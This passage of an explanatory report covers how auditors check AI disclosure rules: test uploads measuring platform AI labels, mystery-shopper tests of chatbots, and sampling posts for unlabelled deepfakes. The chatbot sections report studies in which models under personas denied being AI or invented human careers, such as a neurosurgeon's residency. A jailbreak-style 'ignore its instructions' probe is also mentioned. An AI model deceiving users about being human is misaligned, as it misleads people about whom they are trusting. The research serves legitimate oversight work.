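Test uploads probably make platforms' labelling look better than it is, because the auditor posts fresh files with their signals intact. Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that ordinary handling of a file before upload can remove the metadata that many platforms rely on. Much of the AI content on social media has passed between several people before anyone posts it, and people who want to deceive can choose tools that add no signals. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a lower labelling rate among deepfakes that real users had posted.

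An empty account that posts 17 synthetic street scenes in a day is also unlike most accounts. A platform might check its posts more closely than usual, or less closely because nobody is viewing them. Real users can also declare their AI content themselves. The test deliberately excludes those declarations, so it measures only the automatic part of a platform's labelling system.

These audits counted labels only on AI-made files, so they measured the platforms' recall but not their precision. A platform that put an AI label on every post would have scored 100% in all of them. An auditor could easily fix this by including genuine phone footage of the same kinds of scene and counting how much of it the platform labels as AI. This check is becoming more important as platforms stop relying on provenance signals alone. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and *X experiments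 with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes X testing its own automated way to detect and tag AI posts. Systems that classify a file by its appearance can catch AI content that carries no provenance signal, but they can also label real photographs as AI.

A test upload also doesn't show whether anyone noticed the label. The researchers deleted their posts partly to avoid having an audience, and an auditor who has just generated a video knows what to look for. Of the six questions, the method answers the first very well and gives some evidence on the third, but it can't answer the fourth or fifth.

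### Whether the generator or the platform failed

The researchers recorded each file's signals, so the 23 unlabelled uploads can be sorted by cause. Ten of the files carried Content Credentials that a free tool could verify, yet the platforms added no label. Four of these were on TikTok, four on X and two on YouTube. TikTok's failures came two months after The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported that the company was taking a seat on the steering committee of the group behind the standard. These ten are the failures for which the platforms are most clearly responsible, though the platforms may have detected the credentials. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

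Another five unlabelled uploads came from Luma, whose files had no machine-readable signal that the researchers could find. The failure was mainly the generator's, although Instagram and YouTube each labelled one Luma file anyway. In the remaining eight cases, six of them from Kling, the file had metadata identifying it as AI-made but no verifiable Content Credentials. The platforms had looked for marks, but apparently not for this kind. For such mismatches, IPTC advises generators to write both the plain metadata field and the signed credentials, and platforms to read both.

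Luma's missing signals did not necessarily breach the provider's marking duty under EU law in September, because systems already on the market still had a grace period. Dynamis LLP's *August Is Upon Us* notes that systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply immediately. The grace period has now ended, so a repeat of the experiment would test a duty that binds all the providers.

California gave generators no such grace period, so since 2 August large providers have had to embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free detector. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that state authorities can seek $5,000 for each day of a violation, but members of the public cannot sue. When Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the detectors in August, they found none at seven of 13 companies. Of the other six, only one had a detector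 that recognised all of the images its own generator had made.

The platforms had weaker duties. Article 50 does not bind a platform that only hosts content, and the law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's guidelines merely encourage such platforms to preserve the marks they receive. The Commission's election guidance under the Digital Services Act recommends but does not require that labels stay attached when users reshare content. A platform that ignored Adobe's credentials in September therefore broke no specific EU rule about reading them, regardless of its public promises.

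From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data and show users clearly and conspicuously whether it identifies content as AI-made, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). Platforms must also let users inspect the data and, as far as technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it. A test upload could check each of these duties in an afternoon. But the law excuses platforms from acting on signals that do not follow widely adopted specifications, so a platform might lawfully leave a Kling video unlabelled even though its metadata records that AI made it.

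## Mystery-shopper tests of chatbots

An auditor can upload a test file to see how a platform handles it, but has to talk to a chatbot to check it. In a mystery-shopper test, a tester poses as an ordinary customer and records what the service does. Consumer regulators have used similar tests on banks and lenders for years.

### How regulators run the tests

The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that works with national bank supervisors, describes the method in its *Methodological Guide to Mystery Shopping* (2021). Supervisors first write a scenario for the tester to act out. In the guide's sample scenario, the tester wants to borrow €150,000 for a house, earns €25,000 a year and knows little about finance. Following the script, the tester avoids technical terms, lets the bank employee explain the loan, and brings up the annual percentage rate only if the employee doesn't.

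After the visit, the tester fills in a form of ideally fewer than 30 questions, most of them about facts. The most useful question for disclosure rules is whether staff volunteered a piece of information, gave it only on request, or didn't give it at all. The form also records whether staff explained the information or merely handed it over. Factual answers are easier to defend than ratings. Investment Executive's *Banks failing customers facing financial hardship* describes a British exercise on basic bank accounts in which the regulator rated 34% of interactions "poor or very poor". A bank could dispute that rating more easily than a finding that nobody mentioned the basic account.

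The testers deceive staff about who they are, so the guide limits what else they may do. They must stay neutral, ask only what an average customer would ask and take no more time than a normal customer. They may not provoke staff or trick them into a mistake. These limits protect employees and make the results more reliable, because a failure that the tester engineered is weak evidence of what customers experience.

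Some regulators send testers in matched pairs to see whether a firm treats some customers worse than others. For *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department sent one Black and one white tester, separately, to each of 50 bank branches. Both posed as well-qualified small business owners seeking credit and audio-recorded every visit. The lenders expressed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers and 23% of the Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment* (2024). Both testers in a pair visited the same branch, so differences between branches can't explain the gap. An auditor could use the same design on a companion chatbot, with two accounts that differ only in the user's stated age, to check whether known minors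 get the reminders that California requires.

The European Banking Authority used its own guide in 2023, with five national supervisors. According to the EBA's announcement (2023), testers approached 37 financial institutions 250 times in branches and 90 times online to ask about personal loans and, in some countries, payment accounts. EU law requires institutions to give customers a standard fee document before they open a payment account. The EBA's full report (2023) found that 63% of institutions did not provide it in branches and 69% did not online.

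The loan documents that testers received in branches had no major defects, but many institutions handed over nothing on the first visit. A supervisor who only read the banks' templates would have missed this. The testers couldn't establish that these institutions had broken the law, because the rule requires the loan document "in good time" before the customer signs, and the testers had to leave before signing anything. Timing is easier to judge for chatbots. Article 50 requires disclosure by the first interaction, so a tester can check it within a minute.

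### How many conversations are enough

A single visit may capture an unusual event. Shearman & Sterling's *European Banking Authority Publishes Report on EU* lists this and the tester's subjective bias among the method's main difficulties. Repeating the visits helps, and a short calculation shows how many are needed.

If a chatbot fails to disclose in 5% of conversations, the chance that it discloses in all of *n* independent conversations is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 conversations and 4.8% for 59. A higher failure rate would make a run without failures even less likely, so an auditor who sees 59 conversations without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

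The number grows quickly if the auditor finds a failure or sets a stricter limit. With one failure, the auditor needs 93 conversations to support the same claim. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 conversations without a failure.

The European exercise averaged about nine visits per institution, which was enough to describe a group of institutions but too few to certify any one of them. Nine visits without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 28%, and a bank that failed one customer in 20 would pass all nine 63% of the time.

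Much smaller samples can show that a problem is widespread. MPA's *Mystery shopping highlights disclosure document failings* reports an older British exercise in which mortgage lenders and brokers broke rules on two required documents in 45 of 82 visits or calls. If the visits and calls were representative, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 44% to 65%, and even the low end is a poor result.

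### An opening notice and a truthful answer

A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI when the conversation opens and again when the user asks. A clear line above the first message saying that the chatbot is an AI would probably satisfy Article 50. Suppose an electricity customer overlooks that line, spends ten minutes disputing a bill with "Sarah", and then asks whether she is a real person. If the chatbot replies that Sarah has worked in billing for six years, the company may still have complied with the letter of the rule, even though its own system led the customer to believe that Sarah is human.

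If a chatbot gives no opening notice but always answers truthfully when asked whether it is an AI, it fails the legal test and informs only the people who think to ask.

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) argues that the laws give little guidance on what reliable disclosure should look like during a conversation. It proposes that a chatbot should say explicitly that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

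Their definition of an adequate answer is fairly strict. "Yes, I'm an AI assistant" counts, but a joke, a change of subject or an offer to get back to the customer's problem does not. The question has to be about whether the speaker is an AI or a human. "Are you a human?" qualifies because no system can be both, but "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a maths tutor?" do not, because an AI can play those roles. The researchers also want developers to build this behaviour into the model so that a company using it can't simply remove it, but a mystery shopper can't tell from a chatbot's answers where the behaviour comes from.

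The researchers give an example of a notice that may follow disclosure rules only in letter. In January 2026, the companion service Character.AI displayed the words "This is A.I." in small type on its chat screen. The researchers suggest that the unobtrusive design may be intentional, because it preserves immersion for users who want it while technically meeting transparency requirements. They offer no evidence about the company's motive, and many Character.AI users presumably know they are talking to an AI. The same small notice would matter more on a bank's website, where a customer might reasonably expect a person.

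### How people ask

A fair test needs the questions that real users ask. *RealityTest* (2026), a later UK AI Security Institute study that Gausen and Wallbridge also worked on, collected such questions on a large scale.

The researchers first surveyed 503 people in the UK and found that 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 90% of the experiences they described involved customer service. The researchers added 50 Reddit threads to cover rarer and more serious cases, such as scams and fake dating profiles.

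They then turned these accounts into scenarios and showed them to more than 750 people from 49 countries, in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin. In one, "Charlie" from a children's charity sends warm, almost instant text messages asking for a monthly donation. The researchers asked participants what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies, and asked the question directly in only 31% of them.

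| What participants did | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" | 30.9% |
| Asked about the speaker's life, background or role | "Are you married?" | 18.0% |
| Asked for something a machine might be unable to do | "Can we video call?" | 10.7% |
| Tried a trick that works on AI systems | Telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe | 3.2% |
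| Did not probe explicitly | Continuing, leaving, or asking about the organisation | 37.3% |

Some participants in the last group misunderstood the task and wrote replies such as "I would ask if it was an AI". Even so, the share of direct questions is probably higher here than in ordinary life, because the researchers had told everyone to find out. Most participants also used AI every day, and the more experienced ones were somewhat more likely to ask directly. Whether people asked directly depended more on the scenario than on their language or background. They were especially reluctant to ask a dating match, perhaps because the question would insult a real person.

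Truthful answers to direct questions can only help users who ask. The model in the study that disclosed most often did so in 92% of its answers to direct questions. If 31% of doubtful users ask directly and all of them use that model, fewer than three in ten doubtful users get a truthful answer. Some of the others will realize by other means that they are talking to a chatbot, but a clear opening notice could reach them all.

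### How often models answer truthfully

The researchers gave each model a role and some context but no instructions about its identity. For example, a model might play a bank's customer service representative partway through a chat about an unfamiliar charge. The researchers then asked it one of the direct questions that participants had written or spoken. They tested 17 models in text and six in speech, repeated each test five times, and graded about 1.7 million answers, including those from follow-up experiments.

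Disclosure rates in text ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In speech, they ranged from 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. Models from the same company could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of answers and its newer GPT-5.1 in 86%.

Models differed clearly, but the wording of the question mattered more. In text conversations, wording explained 26% of the variation in disclosure and the choice of model explained 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. The exact ratio would change with a different selection of models. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed only about 40% of the time in response to the least effective questions. The language of the conversation explained at most 3% of the variation.

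The scenario also had a large effect. Models disclosed in 17% of answers when playing a dating match and in 35% to 40% when playing a customer service agent. Disclosure was lowest in some of the situations where mistaking the model for a person would do the most damage. Long conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more or much less, depending on the subject.

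Gausen and colleagues' earlier, narrower test, which used only 20 machine-generated questions, all in English, also found that disclosure depended on the model's role. Most of the six models disclosed almost every time as a helpful assistant. When given a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most disclosed less than half the time. Operators can also suppress disclosure almost entirely with a short instruction, even in models that otherwise disclose reliably.

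An auditor therefore learns more from the 59 conversations if each one uses a different question, drawn at random from those that users ask. Sending one question 59 times mostly measures how the chatbot responds to that question. In *RealityTest*, the five repeats of an identical test all received the same grade in 52% to 89% of cases, depending on the text model. The written questions from *RealityTest* are public, so auditors can easily use them, but developers could also train their models to recognise them. A regulator that tested companies every year would be wise to collect new questions and keep them private.

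### Questions about expertise

Users who don't directly ask whether they are talking to an AI often ask about the speaker's background, and a chatbot can mislead them without denying that it is an AI. Diep (2025) tested this in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* with 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Diep gave each model one of four professional personas or one of two neutral set-ups, and asked four questions about its knowledge and expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. Diep never asked whether it was an AI. An answer counted as disclosure if the model acknowledged in any way that it was an AI, for instance by mentioning its training data. The main experiment produced 19,200 answers from 4,800 conversations.

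With neutral instructions, the models disclosed that they were AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers, but with a professional persona they did so in 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for a financial advisor, 34.3% for a small business owner, 26.5% for a classical musician and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. On the opening question, the rate for the neurosurgeon persona was 3.8%. In one conversation, a model described attending medical school, completing a six-year residency and performing thousands of operations over 25 years.

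The persona instructions partly explain these answers, because they gave the models a human career, such as the neurosurgeon's 25 years of experience. Each persona had only one wording, so the differences between professions may come from the wording rather than the profession. But a company that wants its medical chatbot to sound authoritative could easily write similar instructions, and a patient who asks about the doctor's training has good reason to want the truth.

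Diep then tried three changes to the neurosurgeon instructions. The first added a sentence telling the model to be honest when a user asked what it really was, and the disclosure rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and describing the persona as role-play lowered it to 12.4%. The models could evidently acknowledge being an AI while keeping the persona, and many did so once the instructions explicitly permitted it. However, the effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another, so a company that adds the sentence still has to test the result.

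### Who grades the answers

All three studies used a language model as the grader because 1.7 million answers are too many for people to read. In *RealityTest*, the grader classified each answer as an explicit disclosure, an explicit claim to be human, or an ambiguous reply. Only an explicit disclosure counted as a success.

The researchers checked the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against human labels on 305 answers. Its kappa with those labels was 0.895, almost as high as the 0.906 between the two human annotators. For explicit disclosures, its precision was 98% and its recall 94%. Errors this small can't explain a gap between 8% and 92%. Kappa fell to 0.725 on answers from the one speech model in the check, so the speech results are less certain.

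Grading errors that hardly matter when comparing models can ruin a compliance test. If a service discloses properly in all 59 conversations, a grader that misses 6% of true disclosures would still report three or four failures on average, and the service would appear to miss the 5% standard. A person therefore needs to read every answer that the grader marks as a failure, and 59 conversations are few enough that the auditor might as well read them all.

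Diep labelled 177 answers by hand, and the grader's labels matched on 168, a kappa of about 0.90. But Diep was the only human annotator, and the grader was also one of the 16 models under test. The grading rule was also lenient, since an answer that mentioned being an AI and then continued with an invented surgical career still counted as disclosure. The 36.2% is therefore better read as the share of answers containing some acknowledgement than as the share that would leave a user properly informed.

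### From a model to a live service

All three studies tested models under instructions the researchers wrote. None was a mystery-shopper test of a live companion, therapy or customer-service chatbot. A live service combines a model with the operator's own instructions, a screen design, filters and often human staff, so it can disclose more or less than the model did in testing. A large, permanent banner could identify the chatbot as an AI even if the model rarely does, or the operator's instructions could stop a model from disclosing when it usually would. Many telephone agents also convert the caller's speech to text before passing it to a language model, which could also affect whether the model discloses.

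The model results also go out of date quickly. *RealityTest* covered models available in spring 2026, and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 shows how much the disclosure rate can change between one company's models. The *RealityTest* figures are evidence that disclosure varies widely, but they are a poor guide to how any particular chatbot behaves in December 2026.

To test one bank's chatbot, an auditor could plan 59 conversations on different days and at different hours. Each tester would raise an ordinary problem, such as an unfamiliar card payment, and record whether a notice appeared before the first reply and what it said. After a few exchanges, the tester would ask about the chatbot's identity in words that no other tester used. The form would record the results for the notice and the answer separately. Under an equivalent of the rule against tricking staff, testers could ask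 "am I talking to a person?" but could not try to break the chatbot's instructions, since an average customer doesn't do that.

A mystery shopper testing a live service may not know whether a person or a machine is replying, a problem that test uploads avoid. A chat agent called "Sarah" who insists that she is human may be telling the truth. One of the Reddit threads in *RealityTest* was about call-centre workers tired of being mistaken for AI. A regulator with legal powers can solve this by noting the time of each conversation and requiring the company to show from its records who or what replied. Outside researchers usually can't demand such records, so they would do better to test services that the operator openly describes as automated somewhere, such as in its terms of use.

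As with test uploads, the tester is looking for the disclosure, so the method can't show whether an ordinary customer would have noticed or understood it.

### Role-play that users have chosen

Some people argue that strict disclosure makes no sense for companion and role-play chatbots. Users who open such an app and pick a character already know that the character is artificial, so a chatbot that keeps interrupting the story to say it is software spoils the illusion they came for without telling them anything new. On this view, an auditor who counts an in-character answer as a failure is measuring the wrong thing.

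Gausen and colleagues accept much of this, so they would require disclosure only when the user directly asks, which lets the user control when the fiction stops. People can also lose track of what they knew at the start, particularly in long and emotional conversations, and a truthful answer gives them a way to check. It isn't clear how often this confusion happens. *RealityTest* classified 356 accounts of uncertainty, of which only seven concerned AI companions or therapy. Companion scenarios had one of the study's highest disclosure rates, 61%, so a chatbot can play a character and still answer truthfully at least some of the time.

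Questions asked inside a story are the difficult cases. In a detective game, a user might ask an android suspect whether it is human, and under the proposed definition the chatbot would have to break character. This disrupts the game only slightly, since the user can resume it in the next message. Mistaking a sincere question from a confused or distressed user for part of the game could be much worse, and a chatbot can't reliably tell sincere questions from in-game ones.

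An agreed phrase that always triggers disclosure would avoid most of the interruptions. The researchers rejected this idea because it would protect only people who had learned the phrase, would work poorly across languages, and would show anyone who wanted to disable disclosure what to target. Compliance would also be very easy to audit, but a chatbot could pass every test and still deceive users who asked in their own words.

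The argument for an exemption depends on the user having chosen the fiction. It doesn't cover a customer who contacts an electricity company and gets "Sarah", because the company chose that role and the customer may not know Sarah is fictional.

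## Sampling public posts to count missing AI labels

Test uploads can't show how often platforms label the AI content that ordinary users post. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many posts need a label, and nobody has a list of them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that TikTok told EU regulators it had labelled more than four million AI-generated videos within a year. That figure doesn't show how many other videos needed a label but didn't get one.

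Researchers sample public posts, judge by eye which ones need a label, and count how many of those have one.

### Collecting the posts

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most detailed audit of this kind at the end of August 2026, on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They chose 15 search terms on subjects where a convincing fake could do public harm, such as "war", "explosion", "migrants" and "trump", and five on AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Using new accounts with default settings, they collected 150 posts per term on each platform. They then removed duplicates, posts with several images or videos, and anything older than the Digital Services Act's risk rules of August 2023, which left 10,722 posts.

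They then extracted the labels from the data that Instagram and TikTok send to the user's device with each post, and from the page code on X and YouTube. An AI label appeared on 34% of the Instagram posts, 21% of the TikTok posts, 12% of the YouTube posts and 5% of the X posts. These percentages can't be used to rank the platforms, because Instagram may have shown the researchers more AI content. To work out coverage, people had to judge the posts one by one, which is slow, so the researchers drew a random subsample of 500, with 100 posts from the risk-related searches and 25 from the AI-related searches on each platform.

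### Turning a legal definition into a coding manual

Three of the researchers coded the 500 posts using a written manual with two main stages. In the first stage, coders decide whether the picture is generated or manipulated, beyond routine edits such as cropping or colour correction. They answer yes only if they see a clear sign, such as garbled lettering, impossible physics or a generator's watermark. In the second stage, they decide whether the post is a deepfake, leaning towards yes when in doubt. They imagine a viewer with weak digital skills who watches the video once at normal speed.

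To count as a deepfake, content must meet four criteria, which the researchers took from the Commission's guidelines. The flood video meets all four because it depicts a place and an event, such a flood could happen, the footage looks like a genuine recording, and a viewer could take it for one. With a dragon in the water, it would have failed the second. A cartoon of the flood would have failed the third, and a news report that showed the clip as an example of AI fakery would probably have failed the fourth.

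In the guidelines, the third test is resemblance to the person, place or event that the content simulates. Coders can't compare a street scene with a street they have never seen, so under the manual they judge photorealism instead. They must also ignore any AI label or watermark when they apply the fourth test. Otherwise a clearly labelled fake would not count as deceptive, and the best-labelled deepfakes would be left out of the calculation.

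Even with the manual, pairs of coders disagreed on 17% of posts at the first stage and on 16% of the deepfake verdicts. Kappa was about 0.68 for both, which is near the top of the study's range for the main categories and which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. But 17% of 450 posts is about 77 posts, slightly more than the total number of deepfakes the study found. Some of these disagreements may only have been about whether a video was wholly or partly generated. The coders settled every case by discussion, which gave each post a final verdict but doesn't show that another team would have reached the same one.

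### The labelling rate for deepfakes

The coders identified 177 posts as generated or manipulated, and 75 of these as deepfakes. Generative AI had probably produced 72 of the 75. Of the deepfakes, 32 came from the AI-related searches and 43 from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had an AI label.

The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 43 runs from about 20% to 47%, so labels were probably missing from at least half of the deepfakes that such searches return. A few contested verdicts could also change the labelling rate noticeably. It would have been 37% if another team had rejected five of the unlabelled deepfakes, or 24% if it had rejected five of the labelled ones. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 340 deepfakes. Since only 11% of the posts from the risk-related searches were deepfakes, two coders would each have to judge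 roughly 3,200 posts to find that many.

The interval also does not account for the choice of search terms. Fifteen other terms would have returned different posts, so the 33% is not a rate for whole platforms. It is also not a rate of lawbreaking, which the researchers did not try to measure. Many of the people who posted the deepfakes were probably acting in a private capacity, and some of the posts are older than the duties in Article 50.

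The 59 deepfakes with view data, from both kinds of search, had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a handful of posts drew most of the views. The 33% labelling rate counts every post equally. The share of views that were of labelled posts could be much higher or lower, depending on whether those few posts had labels.

Counting other kinds of disclosure would not change the results much. The coders found a visible AI mark inside the picture, such as a watermark, in 31 of the 141 posts that were AI-generated or 3D-rendered. The only mark on 14 of those 31 was a small Gemini sign in the corner. All but six of the 31 already had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption. Only one of the deepfakes from the risk-related searches had a caption that mentioned AI.

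### Fakes that the coders missed

The 43 deepfakes include only those the coders recognised, and they may have missed the most convincing ones. The measured labelling rate could therefore be too high or too low.

The true rate would be lower than 33% if skilled deceivers both make more convincing fakes and remove the provenance signals that platforms rely on. If the coders had missed ten unlabelled deepfakes, for instance, the rate would fall to 26%. The manual may add to this bias because it lets coders treat a generator's watermark or a mention of AI in the caption as evidence. A video that still has its watermark has probably been edited little, so the metadata that platforms read is more likely to have survived. Some of the fakes that coders can spot most easily are therefore also the easiest for platforms to label.

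A platform can also recognise fakes that no human could, because it can read the file's metadata. Five posts that the coders had not identified as AI-made had an AI label, although the coders had spent a long time on each without finding a clear sign of AI. If all five were deepfakes from the risk-related searches, the rate would rise to 40%. But the labels may have been applied to genuine footage by mistake, and the posts alone are not enough to determine which is true.

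An auditor could estimate how many AI videos the coders miss by adding some made for the test to the sample and counting how many the coders catch. Adding footage known to be genuine would show how often they mistake real videos for AI.

### Earlier audits

Stanusch and colleagues work at AI Forensics, a research organisation that investigates online platforms. In June 2025 they examined the top 30 search results in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags on subjects such as Donald Trump, the Pope, history and health. Two coders judged each post without seeing whether it had a label. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery.

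Stanusch and colleagues reported that 58% of TikTok's AI videos had no label on 16 June and 41% had none on 26 June, counting an AI mention in the caption or hashtags as a label. The 41% is probably the share with a label, reported by mistake as the share without one. In their breakdown for 26 June, 62% of the AI videos in the Spanish results had a disclosure, as did 45% in the German results and 23% in the Polish results. Weighted by the number of AI videos in each country, these figures average about 41%. The share without a label was therefore probably almost the same on both dates, at nearly 60%.

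The Instagram results are much weaker evidence, because the coders found only 13 AI posts. Three had a label, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 50%. The TikTok sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because 121 of the 140 different AI videos came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI-made. Such an account probably labels all of its videos or none, so ten videos from one account give little more information than one. Labels were much rarer on videos that mixed AI imagery with ordinary footage (17%) than on wholly AI-made ones (53%).

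The master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) instead used hashtags such as #ai and #aiart to find videos. Kuipers collected 12,315 in March 2025 and found labels on 51.9% of the YouTube Shorts and 36.9% of the TikToks. Some videos didn't need a label because they only gave tips on using AI tools, so Kuipers checked a sample of 616 by hand against each platform's rules. Among the sampled videos that needed a label, 67% of the TikToks and 63% of the YouTube Shorts had one.

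Kuipers chose the sample so that half the videos on each platform had a label, so those two figures don't measure coverage. To correct for this, out of every 100 TikToks in the full collection, about 37 had a label and, judging by the hand check, 36 of those needed it. Of the 63 without a label, 48% needed one, which is about 30 videos. Labels therefore covered 36 of the 66 videos that needed them, or about 54%. The same calculation gives about 65% for YouTube, which reverses the order of the two platforms.

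Kuipers also found that 105 of the 154 labelled YouTube videos in the sample did not need their label, though the labels were accurate. Nearly all of these videos were obviously unrealistic, and YouTube's rules exempt such content.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

Put in order of date, the audits seem to show labelling getting worse.

| Audit | Search terms | What needed a label | What counted as a label | Share labelled |
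|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuipers, March 2025 | AI-related hashtags | Content covered by the platform's own rules | The platform's label | TikTok about 54%, YouTube about 65% (corrected) |
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | General hashtags | Any AI imagery | The platform's label or, on TikTok, an AI mention in the caption or hashtags | TikTok about 42%, Instagram 3 of 13 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Risk-related keywords | Deepfakes as EU guidelines define them | The platform's label | 33% across four platforms |

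The audits differ in every column, and the difference in search terms alone could produce the decline. People who tag a video #aiart are already disclosing that they used AI, so they are more likely to add a label as well. Rijsbosch and colleagues found much higher labelling rates among AI content from their AI-related searches than from their risk-related ones. Across both kinds of search, 58% of the AI content they identified had a label or a visible mark in the picture, and they concluded that labelling had improved since the earlier studies.

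Upload dates within a single collection don't reliably show a trend either. In the August 2026 collection, newer posts were more likely to have a label, with a sharp rise on YouTube for posts from the third quarter of 2026. YouTube had introduced its internal detection system before that rise, which may explain it. But people may also have uploaded more AI videos or labelled more of them, and platforms can add labels to old posts years later. To measure a trend, an auditor would have to repeat the same searches with the same manual, and ideally have coders judge old and new posts in mixed order without knowing the dates.

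### Labels from creators and labels from platforms

In 2025 creators added almost all of the AI labels on TikTok. Kuipers found that creators had labelled 35.3% of the sampled TikToks and TikTok itself had labelled 1.5%. Stanusch and colleagues found only one label that TikTok had added. In August 2025, AI Forensics looked at accounts that mass-produce AI videos and found that creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok 1%.

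By August 2026, creators had added only 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram. The researchers could not tell who had added the labels on X and YouTube. The share of TikTok's labels that the platform added itself rose from about 4% to about 60%. The samples differ here too, but different search terms are unlikely to explain so large a change. TikTok also automatically labelled 10 of the 17 test uploads in September 2026, which would be unlikely if it still relied on creators to add labels.

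The shift matters because a creator's label depends on the creator's honesty. Someone who wants viewers to think a fake explosion is real will not declare it, so a system that relies on declarations works worst for the most harmful posts. A platform's label depends on signals in the file or on the platform's ability to recognise AI imagery, so a deceiver has to find a way around these checks.

Each of the 14 labels on deepfakes from the risk-related searches could have come from the poster or the platform, so the 33% is the share of these posts that had a label, not a measure of how well the platforms detect AI content. An audit of a particular company's compliance would need to separate the company's labels from the platform's. If an insurer posts a deepfake advertisement without a label and TikTok adds one, viewers learn that it is AI-generated even though the insurer disclosed nothing.

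### Why auditors scrape

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. TikTok and Meta do this mainly through official research interfaces, where approved researchers can search posts and retrieve data about them. These interfaces don't provide AI labels, so an audit of the labels can't rely on them alone.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared the data available through platforms' official research interfaces with what ordinary users receive. They ran fake accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German election campaigns and recorded everything that Instagram's and TikTok's recommendation feeds sent to the browser. They then searched for the same 4,000-plus posts through the official interfaces and could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

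Most of Instagram's gap came from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the posts. The missing label data is a more persistent problem. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields and the research interface supplied 100. Some of the missing fields seem to record AI detection, but the platforms don't document them, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning from the names. Rijsbosch and colleagues gave the lack of label data as their reason for not using the interfaces.

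Auditors therefore scrape posts, using software to open them as a user would and copy what appears. This gives them the labels, but it is laborious and fragile. Kuipers had to solve TikTok's CAPTCHAs by hand, and acknowledged that scraping may breach the platforms' terms of service. In June 2025 Instagram's website did not display AI labels, so Stanusch and colleagues had an automated Android phone open each post's menu in the app. A researcher interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) could collect TikTok data by scraping, but not at scale.

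Scraping can also fail without warning. Kuipers's script recognised a YouTube label by the name of an element in the page's code. If YouTube renamed that element, the script would find no labels, and an auditor who didn't check some posts by eye could wrongly report that YouTube had stopped labelling.

The results also depend on when posts are collected. Bekavac and Mayer found that between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts they had recorded were unavailable when they checked over the following weeks. At the last check, 46% of the political posts were gone, compared with 21% of the others. An auditor who collects posts late will miss many of the fakes that a platform chose to remove, and removal may protect later viewers better than a label would. TikTok also requires users of its research interface to delete their copies of unavailable posts, so a second team could not re-examine the verdicts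 on them.

By early 2026, the European Commission had fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access to data, and had issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on the same issue.

### Election campaigns and newspapers

An auditor can avoid part of the sampling problem by studying election campaigns. Parties and candidates have a limited number of official accounts, so the auditor could examine every post from a campaign instead of relying on search terms. The AI Act's exemption for private individuals also would not cover a party's professional use of AI. Coders would still have to recognise the AI content. AI Forensics has examined AI imagery in several elections, including French parties' campaign material in 2024. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary, these small audits found that most of the AI posts had no label.

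AI-written text is almost impossible to recognise by eye, so researchers use software. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The AI detector Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles by hand for disclosure and found none from the author in 96.5% of cases and none from the publisher in 94%.

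The 9% figure is sensitive to the detector's mistakes, because most articles are human-written and even a low rate of false alarms would add many to the count. False alarms also inflate the share of articles with no disclosure, since a journalist who wrote an article unaided has no AI use to disclose, but this effect is small. If 20 of the 200 articles were false alarms, 173 of the remaining 180, or 96%, would still lack a disclosure.

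Few of these articles would necessarily have broken a rule like the EU's. Article 50's editorial exception would let a newspaper publish AI-written articles without telling its readers, as long as its editors reviewed them and took responsibility for them.

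## Crawls and experiments on cookie banners

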